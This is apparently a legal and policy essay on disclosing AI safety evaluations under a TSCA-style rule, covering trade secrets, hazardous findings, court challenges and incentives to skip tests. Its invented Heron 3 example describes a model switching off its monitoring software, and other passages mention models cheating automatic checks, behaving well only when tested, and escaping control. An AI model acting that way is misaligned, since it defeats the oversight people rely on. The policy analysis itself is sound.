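These conditions can reverse the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated bank on each attempt. A test with a single attempt will usually report a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once. A reader who sees only "the model failed" can't tell whether the model is incapable of breaking in or failed by chance.

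The definition of a safety evaluation should also cover tests of safeguards. TSCA's definition includes studies of workers' exposure, because the harm a chemical does depends partly on how much of it reaches people. Similarly, the danger of a capable model depends partly on whether its filters and monitoring work. If the AI definition covered only a model's abilities, developers could withhold evidence of weak monitoring, such as the examples METR saw in Anthropic's internal risk report.

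The appeals court rejected the Environmental Defense Fund's argument that a study includes the name of the company behind it. An AI rule could settle this question by defining an evaluation to include who ran it, who paid for it and whether the developer could change the report before publication.

Transcripts raise a commercial problem that rat studies don't, because they consist largely of the model's own output, which competitors can use to train their models. This is one reason some developers hide a model's full reasoning even from paying customers. The worry is reasonable for very large collections, but a few dozen transcripts would add little to what a competitor can get by buying access to the model. For the rare large collection, the agency could publish a random sample and every run in which the model did something dangerous.

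### Which model the results describe

The AI counterpart of a chemical's name is the exact version of the model. A developer may update a model without changing its public name, or sell it with different safeguards to different customers. A hospital that reads only that "a recent model" refused dangerous requests can't tell whether it has bought that model.

Disclosing a model's version should be much less contentious than disclosing a chemical's name, because a competitor can learn what to make from a molecular structure but not from a version number. The exception is a model that nobody outside the company knows about, because, as Hattingh points out, the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could itself be a trade secret.

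An agency could give each unreleased model a code, as EPA gives confidential chemicals unique identifiers, and reveal which model the code refers to when the model is released. EPA was slow to assign many of its identifiers, so the AI agency should assign each code when it receives the model's first evaluation.

### Training methods, code and weights

TSCA's exception for manufacturing processes would become an exception for information on how to train or build a model. Developers could keep their training methods, code and weights (the numbers a model learns during training) secret. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so publishing them would give away the product.

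Safety is another reason for this limit, and a stronger one than it is for most chemical recipes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that secret training techniques could let others build powerful models with fewer resources, and suggests that governments may have to restrict their publication. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* goes further and recommends that agencies not collect such techniques at all. This would prevent agencies from leaking them and is sensible for most training details, but the agency still needs some details, such as whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

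Developers could overuse the limit by treating their tests as part of the process. Hattingh imagines a company that invents a highly efficient way of testing models, which competitors could copy once they learned the basic idea. Under the bills he criticised, the company could black out the whole procedure. TSCA's limit covers only how a company makes or processes a chemical, so a new way of examining rat livers would be public. Kapczynski notes a similar dispute in which airbag manufacturers argued unsuccessfully that their products' performance characteristics were trade secrets.

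Making and testing are harder to separate in AI than in chemicals, because developers can use the same tasks for both. The rule could define the evaluation to include any test that a developer cites as evidence of safety, whatever else the developer uses it for.

The rule should also define "disclose", since EPA and the chemical industry never agreed on when a chemical's name discloses the process for making it. One possible definition would protect a passage only if a skilled competitor could use it to reproduce a training method, and would never protect results. Under that definition, Anthropic could withhold how it used AI to speed up its research, but not its estimate of the speed-up.

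Sometimes a model is dangerous because of how it was trained. It might learn to cheat, for example, because its training rewarded it for passing automatic checks, regardless of how it passed them. The U.S. Code already lets EPA disclose "a general description of a process" even when the details are confidential. An AI agency could likewise disclose that the model was rewarded for passing automatic checks, while keeping the reward formula confidential.

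### Why training data needs no limit of its own

The closest AI equivalent of a mixture's proportions is the makeup of the training data, such as how much of it is computer code and how much comes from books. Beyer's bill calls for a summary of the data's sources and a "broad description" of its size and composition, not exact percentages.

The exact proportions of the training data can help a competitor, but where they do, the limit for training methods would already protect them. A separate limit for proportions, modelled on TSCA's, would mainly give developers a way to hide safety information. For example, if a developer says its model is safe because it removed nearly all virology papers from the training data, the share that remained is evidence for that claim, and the separate limit would let the developer withhold it.

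Reporting a range instead of an exact figure would often give outside experts enough information while protecting the developer's secrets. For example, a developer could report that virology made up less than 0.1% of its data. A biologist could learn a good deal from that, and it would reveal almost nothing to competitors. Similarly, TSCA lets EPA publish a range for production volumes if a specific total would reveal confidential information.

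### Models used only inside the company

Public release is the obvious AI counterpart of offering a chemical for "commercial distribution". A rule limited to released models would leave out those that a developer uses only in its own work. Those models could still cause harm, for instance by sabotaging the developer's research or escaping its control.

TSCA's exclusion also covers some chemicals that nobody sells yet. An AI rule could likewise cover any model a developer uses, so the draft clause includes models used in the company's "own operations".

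*AI Model Registries* warns that sharing information about models could encourage developers to race to the next milestone and neglect safety. Publishing evaluations that reveal a much stronger unreleased model might well have this effect on the developer's rivals. The rule could let developers delay publication by, say, six months for unreleased models, with no delay for evidence of serious danger. The agency would still receive the evaluations immediately.

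"Release" also needs a definition, because developers often give a new model to selected customers first. The FRONTIER Act treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. But if the customer has to keep the deployment confidential for security reasons, the developer can postpone its public report until it deploys the model without that condition. If only a military agency uses the model, the developer might never have to publish the report. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent that, and the developer could redact anything still sensitive.

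### Redactions, reasons and time limits

TSCA's provision on documents that mix protected and unprotected information could carry over almost unchanged. A developer could black out a customer's name or a line of code, but could not withhold the whole evaluation because it contained such details.

The rule on substantiation should be stricter than TSCA's, which generally lets companies claim manufacturing processes as confidential without giving reasons. In AI, companies would probably claim training methods most often. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies assert trade secrets even when the information may not qualify, and nobody can tell without some form of disclosure. Buccafusco et al. (2025) add that trade secret law protects both useful and harmful secrets, with no easy way to tell them apart when a company makes its claim. An agency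 that already has the full evaluation can at least read the passage that a company claims is secret.

Hattingh's procedure would suit this review. The developer would submit its redactions with reasons, and the official could reject them after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to convey the information. Outsiders should also be able to start a review, as they can under TSCA by filing a FOIA request. The FRONTIER Act lets only officials do so.

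Under TSCA, EPA has 90 days to decide a confidentiality claim, and the claim stands if EPA misses the deadline. A newer AI model may replace the one in the report before a 90-day review ends, so a 30-day limit would be more useful. If the agency misses that deadline, a purely commercial claim should fail. A claim that publication would help someone build a weapon should still stand, because otherwise the agency's delay would put the public at risk.

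A TSCA confidentiality claim usually lasts ten years, which is also too long for AI. Many training methods will lose their commercial value much sooner, as competitors discover them or find better ones, so two years with the option to renew seems more reasonable. To renew a claim, a developer should have to show that the method is still secret and still commercially valuable.

### Findings that would help an attacker

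TSCA has no exception for information that could help someone do harm. A study showing that a solvent damages the liver is of little use to a criminal, but an AI evaluation might include the model's working instructions for making a toxin, or a phrase that reliably switches off its safeguards. Publishing those passages could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. *AI Model Registries* predicts that any register of AI models will contain such hazardous information as well as commercial secrets.

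Developers and officials may apply the label to anything alarming. An attacker can learn something from nearly every bad result, if only that the model is worth trying. But the public has the strongest claim to these results. The limit should therefore cover only the details someone would need to cause harm, never the finding itself. For example, an agency could publish that amateurs completed twice as many steps towards a weapon with the model's help as without it, without saying which steps.

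Secrecy can also become a substitute for fixing the problem, which computer security experts call "security by obscurity". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that companies in that field also resisted transparency by appealing to trade secrets and innovation. Transparency grew anyway, and it does not appear to have crippled the industry. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The same practice would work for a phrase that defeats a filter, as long as the developer can update the filter, but not for instructions for making a toxin, which stay dangerous even after the developer updates its model.

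Even if Congress adopted this limit, the government could still withhold an evaluation by classifying it. According to an August 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, the White House was keeping even "relatively safe information" about the federal testing framework secret, including its criteria for evaluating models, and was not publishing the results. A statute could require an unclassified version of every evaluation that gives at least the main result and an outline of the method.

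The rule could also let some readers see more than the public does. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten 2023) describes how regulators can release trade secrets to selected noncommercial users while blocking commercial uses. This would work well for disputed training details, since an academic can check a developer's claims without competing with it. For weapons information, the agency would also have to vet the readers for security. In both cases, these readers must be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's permission. METR needed that permission from Anthropic.

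### Tests that publication would spoil

Publishing an AI test can change how later models perform on it, whereas publishing a toxicity study doesn't change how animals react to the chemical. Developers train models on text from the internet, so the test's questions and answers may end up in the training data. A high score might then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises the test may behave well during it and badly elsewhere.

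A good test can be expensive to write, and evaluators need to reuse it to compare one model with the next. If every question became public after the first use, they would have to keep writing new ones and could no longer compare models on the same questions. A limit on disclosing tests still in use is therefore justified.

But readers can't judge a score without some idea of the questions, which might be too easy or have wrong answers. A developer could also keep a flawed test "in use" for years to avoid criticism. When disclosure would let people game a system, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests starting by requiring the information they can't exploit, such as the sources of the system's data. For a test, this would include what the questions cover, how many there are, who wrote them, how the evaluators scored the answers and how well human experts did. The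 agency could also publish a random tenth of the questions, let vetted researchers see the rest, and release everything once the evaluators retire the test.

The limit should apply only if the developer certifies that it kept the test out of its training data. If its own training team has used the questions, the test is already spoiled, and secrecy would protect only the inflated score.

Beyer's bill largely avoids this problem by requiring only results on public or industry-standard benchmarks. Many of the questions in those benchmarks are already available, so publication does little further damage. But the requirement would not cover the private tests that developers and outside evaluators write for dangerous abilities, and those tests are often the ones worth reading about.

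### An invented report, line by line

Tidewell, a fictional developer, releases a model called Heron 3 and submits an evaluation report to the agency. The table applies the draft clause to the report's contents. "Protected" means Tidewell can keep the information secret if it gives reasons the agency accepts.

| Contents of the report | Result | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The results are for the June 3 version of Heron 3, with its safety filter off | Public | The model's identity and the test conditions are part of the evaluation |
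| 60 people with no laboratory training planned how to make a toxin, half of them with Heron and half with only a search engine | Public | Methods are part of the evaluation |
| Experts gave the plans an average of 46 points out of 100 with Heron and 31 without | Public | This is the main result |
| The two production steps on which Heron helped most | Protected | They would help someone make the toxin |
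| Heron switched off its monitoring software in 7 of 50 simulated office tasks | Public | This is a result |
| The transcripts of those seven runs | Disputed | They are underlying information, but they include the wording of seven tasks |
| The wording of the other 43 tasks | Protected | Tidewell still uses them and has kept them out of its training data |
| With the filter on, 12 of 200 harmful requests got through | Public | Tests of safeguards count as evaluations |
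| A phrase that reliably defeats the filter | Protected | It would help an attacker until Tidewell repairs the filter |
| Heron began switching off the monitor after training on automatically graded tasks | Disputed | It explains the danger but hints at the training method |
| The formula that graded those tasks | Protected | It discloses how to train the model |
| Virology papers made up 0.02% of the training data | Disputed | It is part of the recipe, but Tidewell cites it as evidence of safety |
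| A larger model, not yet released, switched off the monitor in 19 of 50 tasks | Disputed | It depends on whether Tidewell uses that model in its own operations |
| A hospital group is negotiating to buy Heron | Protected | It is not part of the evaluation |

Under SB 53, by contrast, nobody outside Tidewell would be entitled to any of the transcripts.

Hattingh's test is useful for the disputed lines because it is based on what the public needs in order to understand the risk. Readers need the seven transcripts to see whether Heron acted on its own initiative or the instructions pushed it towards switching off the monitor. Publishing them would spoil seven tasks, which Tidewell can replace, and leave 43 for comparing Heron with later models. The agency should probably release the transcripts after removing any commands that would show others how to evade the monitor.

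The sentence about automatically graded tasks describes the training only in general terms, so it should be public. For the virology papers, the agency could publish "less than 0.1%" and keep the exact figure secret.

The larger model is the hardest case. It switched off the monitor in 38% of the tasks, compared with 14% for Heron, so this result may be the most important in the report. If Tidewell's engineers already use the model to write code, it is in use in the company's operations, and the result must be made public by the end of any permitted delay. If they have only tested it, the draft clause doesn't apply. Tidewell would still have to tell the agency about a serious danger, but the public might not learn of the result until the company released the model or began using it in its operations.

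## Would such a rule survive in court, and would developers test less?

If Congress adopted the draft clause, Tidewell, the invented developer of Heron 3, could challenge it on two constitutional grounds. Tidewell could argue that publishing its evaluations takes its property without compensation, violating the Fifth Amendment, or that requiring it to submit them compels speech, violating the First Amendment. It could also respond outside court by testing its models less.

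### Whether fair warning defeats the property claim

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company had no claim over safety data it submitted knowing that EPA could publish them. A developer that submits an evaluation after the AI rule takes effect would also know that it could be published. But some developers have already given officials test results that the officials or the law promised to keep secret. Those results resemble the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law made a similar promise, so publishing them could be a taking. The rule should therefore apply only to evaluations submitted after it takes effect.

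The Court relied both on the warning Monsanto had received and on what Monsanto got in return for its data, a registration that let it sell its pesticide. Warning alone can't be enough, because Congress could then announce that it will seize every house built after next January and owe the builders nothing. AI developers generally don't need a licence to release a model, so it is less clear what they would get in exchange for their evaluations.

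The federal appeals court for New England considered this problem in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required cigarette makers to report the ingredients they added to each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking this could reduce risks to public health. The companies knew this before submitting anything, but still won. Judge Torruella's lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered the companies no special benefit. They could already sell cigarettes legally, and the state could not demand their recipes as a condition of continuing to do so.

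The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled more favorably for the government in 2025. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report their costs, their profits, and the reasons for large price increases. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that any release of a trade secret under this exception would be a taking, and a district judge agreed. The appeals court reversed, in an opinion reprinted in the appendix to PhRMA's petition to the Supreme Court (PhRMA 2026). Judge Koh reasoned that access to a highly regulated market was itself the benefit, and that a company could stop selling in Oregon if it valued its secrets more than its sales there.

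Her decision does not stop a company from suing if Oregon publishes a particular trade secret of great commercial value. Oregon had never released a claimed trade secret, although PhRMA counted more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by December 2023. PhRMA was therefore challenging the exception in the abstract and had to show that every possible release would be a taking.

The Supreme Court has also cast some doubt on whether permission to sell counts as a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to give it 47% of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Court refused to treat this as a voluntary exchange like Monsanto's. But it distinguished raisins from hazardous products that companies may sell only on condition of "disclosure of health, safety, and environmental information related to those hazards".

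That distinction is the best answer to *Philip Morris*. The cigarette makers were protecting recipes, which TSCA's mixture limit would also partly protect. An AI rule modelled on TSCA would make test results public but protect training methods. Koh also wrote that companies' expectations of secrecy may be especially weak for health and safety information, citing TSCA as an example. Under *Monsanto*, a developer has no claim to profits it loses because customers learn that its product is dangerous.

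The strength of Tidewell's claim would depend on which model it evaluated. If it releases Heron 4 after the law takes effect, it submits its results in exchange for access to the market, which should be enough to defeat the claim in the Ninth Circuit and, for safety information, probably elsewhere. Old evaluations of Heron 3 are a little harder to defend disclosing, since Tidewell is already selling that model. The hardest case is a model that Tidewell uses only in its own operations, because Tidewell gets no market access in return for its results and can't avoid the duty by selling abroad. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a licence for the most powerful models, including those that developers use only internally, and making disclosure a condition of the licence.

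The Supreme Court may soon change the law on these questions. PhRMA, which is challenging an Oregon law, has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). On June 22, 2026, the justices invited the federal government to give its views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, reports in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court eventually hears roughly 70–75% of cases in which it does this. A ruling for PhRMA would weaken the argument from market access, though it might do less damage to a rule limited to safety results, because Oregon's law mainly concerns prices.

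Even if a developer won, the results could be published. Under *Monsanto*, a company with a valid claim against the federal government can seek compensation but can't block disclosure. Compensation for a result that competitors can't use should be small. A state would be in a weaker position if its law provided no way to pay compensation.

### Facts and forced opinions

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that judges apply one of three tests to laws that compel companies to disclose information. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something. It requires the law to directly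 advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most disclosure laws survive it.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled on several disclosure laws from California and Oregon.

| Law | What companies had to disclose | What the court did |
| --- | --- | --- |
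| Berkeley's mobile phone ordinance | A warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | Upheld it in 2019 under the lenient test |
| California's warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller | A warning about cancer | Ruled against it in 2023 because scientists disagreed about the risk |
| California's AB 587, on social media | Reports on how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state | Blocked the reports in 2024 under strict scrutiny |
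| California's law on children's safety online | Reports on the risks their products pose to children, and on how they reduce those risks | Blocked the reports in 2024 under strict scrutiny |
| Oregon's drug price law | Costs, profits and reasons for price increases | Upheld it in 2025 under intermediate scrutiny |

The social media ruling shows most clearly how the court separates facts from opinions. The court suggested that California could require a company to publish its existing rules on what users may post. But the state's reports would have required a company to say what it considered hate speech or extremism, which is a political question. In the Oregon case, the court did not consider a drug company's reasons for raising a price to be a comparable opinion. The state said a list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. Judge Bea dissented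 on this point because he thought the law forced companies to give their opinions on a heated political subject.

The ruling on children's safety is the most worrying one for AI, since assessing whether a product might harm children is quite like an AI safety evaluation. But the court was partly concerned that businesses had to give opinions on which online content was harmful, which could lead to censorship. A test of whether Heron switches off its monitoring software doesn't require Tidewell to judge anyone else's speech.

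The wording of the duty will matter a great deal. The law could require developers to report facts, such as "Heron switched off the monitor in 7 of 50 tasks." If it also required them to make judgments on questions that divide experts, such as "Heron poses a low risk of catastrophe," courts might treat it no more leniently than they treated the glyphosate warning. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For safety tests, the law would ask for the instructions, number of attempts and results, along with any conclusions the developer has already written down for its own use, and leave the agency to reach its own conclusion about the risk.

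The draft clause is most vulnerable where it covers models that developers use only internally. These models are not sold, so a court might not treat information about them as commercial speech, and might then apply strict scrutiny. The government could argue that it has a compelling interest in preventing catastrophic accidents, but it would still have to show that publication, rather than confidential reports, was necessary.

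### xAI's suit against California

In AI, the first major test of these arguments concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, how much there is and whether any of it is copyrighted.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over the law on December 29, 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague about how much detail developers must give.

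On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. He was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used the lenient test outside cases of misleading advertising. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would win later.

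xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

A state could describe almost any business secret as useful to consumers, so it is reasonable to ask where the limits are. The Oregon opinion partly answers this. The court accepted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest, but found that Oregon had the more specific aim of helping buyers negotiate with companies that knew much more than they did. A legislature that wants safety results published should likewise explain what people would do with them. For example, a hospital could use the results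 to decide whether to let a model handle patients' records.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and points out that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were trade secrets. xAI also argued that the summaries can't be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them. The brief replies that a tobacco company has no economic reason to disclose the dangers of smoking either. That is a good reply because disclosure laws would have little purpose if they covered only what companies already wanted to say.

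The comparison with ingredients helps xAI's property claim more than its speech claim. The makeup of the training data is part of the recipe for a model, and xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals decide what to collect. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A developer would find it harder to make xAI's argument about test results, because rivals can usually learn much less from them about how to build the model.

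A broad free-speech ruling for xAI, however, could affect requirements to disclose safety results as much as those to disclose training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that such a ruling could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, one of the lawyers who wrote the brief for California, thinks the state will probably win, but says that even unsuccessful suits can interrupt these laws unpredictably if companies keep asking courts to suspend them.

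### Making a company publish, or publishing what it submits

AB 2013, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all make developers publish information themselves. Under TSCA and the draft AI clause, a company only submits its study, and the agency releases it.

Courts have generally been more comfortable with the government publishing information itself than with it making companies do so, though the public gets the same information either way. In 1988, the Supreme Court rejected a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. The Court said the state could instead collect the figures and publish them itself. The Ninth Circuit similarly suggested that California could post information about glyphosate on its own website.

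This approach spares the company from delivering an unwelcome message to its own customers. Companies also report to agencies all the time. The Oregon opinion gives tax forms, accident reports for medical devices and EPA's rules for certain chemicals as examples, and notes that agencies commonly publish what they receive. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all such reports, much ordinary regulation would be in doubt.

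xAI relies on the same distinction in its own case. The company argues that the Oregon ruling doesn't help California because Oregon's drug companies report to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers publish. If the Ninth Circuit accepts this, California could respond by having developers send their summaries to the state, which would post them.

But the distinction would not guarantee success. The court applied strict scrutiny to the reports on children's safety even though companies would have sent them to the government confidentially. In the Oregon case, the judges saw good reasons not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to reports to the government, but they upheld the law after classifying the reports as commercial speech. xAI's objection also extends beyond laws that make companies publish information. The Supreme Court's docket for the Oregon case, *Pharmaceutical Research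 and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that xAI filed a brief in March. Morgan, who praises the brief, summarises its warning that governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting.

The legally safest design is therefore to have developers submit factual evaluations to an agency, which then publishes them. Requiring a developer to write a new public statement about its product's dangers would be riskier. If the agency only releases an existing record in response to a FOIA request, the developer's compelled-speech complaint is even weaker, though it could still object to having had to submit the record.

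### The case for not looking

A developer can avoid having to publish a bad result by not running the test. Suppose a test of Heron costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious danger. Finding the danger early would save Tidewell $30 million in later repairs and lawsuits, so the test would save $6 million on average, or $5 million after paying for the test. Now suppose that publishing a bad result would cost Tidewell $40 million in lost sales. That adds an expected cost of $8 million, so Tidewell would be $3 million better off on average if it didn't test.

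Tidewell could also run a weaker test. It might give Heron one attempt instead of ten, or stop before the model has learned to use its tools well. Or it could test thoroughly and write a vague report, replacing "the model succeeded in 7 of 50 tasks" with "the model showed limited concerning behaviour". The public would then have a right to a report with little information in it, and Tidewell's own engineers might lose a frank account of the problem.

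There is already some reason to worry that mandatory disclosure would make developers less frank. Anthropic's confidential estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was less reassuring than the wording it published. If the law had required Anthropic to publish that estimate, the company might have written it more cautiously.

AI developers have reasons to test that chemical companies lack. They need to know what a model can do in order to improve it, and many safety tests cost little once the model exists. Outsiders can also test a released model. If Tidewell skips a test and a university finds the danger a month later, Tidewell gets the bad publicity anyway and looks careless as well. This pressure is much weaker for unreleased models, which outsiders generally can't test without permission.

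### What happened with chemicals and medicines

In its 2005 review, GAO reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of premanufacture notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. One possible explanation is that companies avoided tests because the results could become public.

But TSCA did not require such tests, and until 2010 a company that wanted to hide a result could usually claim it as confidential. Pesticide companies, by contrast, kept testing after Congress opened the safety studies of registered pesticides to the public in 1978, because they could not register a product without the results. The low share for new chemicals is therefore better evidence that companies skip optional tests than that publication discourages testing.

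A 2007 law requires sponsors of many clinical trials of drugs and medical devices to post a summary of the results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. The government had not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

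So sponsors ignoring the duty was a more visible problem than a drop in trials. But drug companies need trials to get approval, just as pesticide companies need tests to register a product. The law might still have discouraged optional trials, such as those comparing an approved drug with a rival's. The compliance figures can't show this, because they count only trials that took place.

Clinical trials also provide evidence on selective reporting. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, only two did. By then, researchers had begun to register their main measure publicly before seeing the results, which made it harder to switch to a more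 favorable one. Other explanations are possible, such as better standard treatment for the comparison group, but the change is large. This suggests that AI developers should register important tests before running them.

For AI, the best available evidence covers what companies disclose, not what they test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 index changed some questions and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect any change in behaviour. Most of this disclosure was voluntary, so a compulsory rule can't explain the low scores. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers run fewer tests when they expect to publish the results. Researchers could use SB 53 to find out, but they would need to know how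 many tests developers ran before 2026, and only the developers have those records.

### Three remedies and their gaps

The simplest remedy is to require the tests. If Tidewell must run the test before releasing Heron, the prospect of lost sales no longer affects whether it tests. The agency would have to set the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and who checks the results. Otherwise developers could comply by running a weak test.

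Required tests work best for dangers that regulators already understand. A standard rat study remains useful for decades, but an AI test may become too easy within a year, and developers may train their models to pass it. An agency also cannot order a test for a danger nobody has thought of. Developers' own researchers often discover such dangers through voluntary experiments, which are the ones that fear of publication is most likely to discourage.

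A duty to report known risks, like TSCA's requirement to send substantial risk notices, covers some of these unexpected findings. But unless companies are also required to test, it gives them a reason not to, because a company that never runs the experiment has nothing to report. Enforcement also depends on the government learning what the company knew. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. EPA said DuPont had evidence by 1981 that the chemical could pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus.

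Courts or legislators could treat a failure to run an obvious test as negligence. If this added $20 million to Tidewell's losses from a danger it had failed to look for, the test would be worth another $4 million on average. Tidewell would then gain $1 million by testing, even if it had to publish the results. The figures are invented, but they show why publication could work better with liability than alone. Judges would still have to decide which tests were obvious at the time.

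Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to avoid bad news about a model, but an evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract may also learn to choose easy tests. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the source of the fraudulent pesticide studies, was an outside laboratory working for manufacturers. An agency could remove most of the pressure to please developers by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all large developers. Even then, outsiders would see only the models they were told about, and a developer's staff would still run most of the early experiments.
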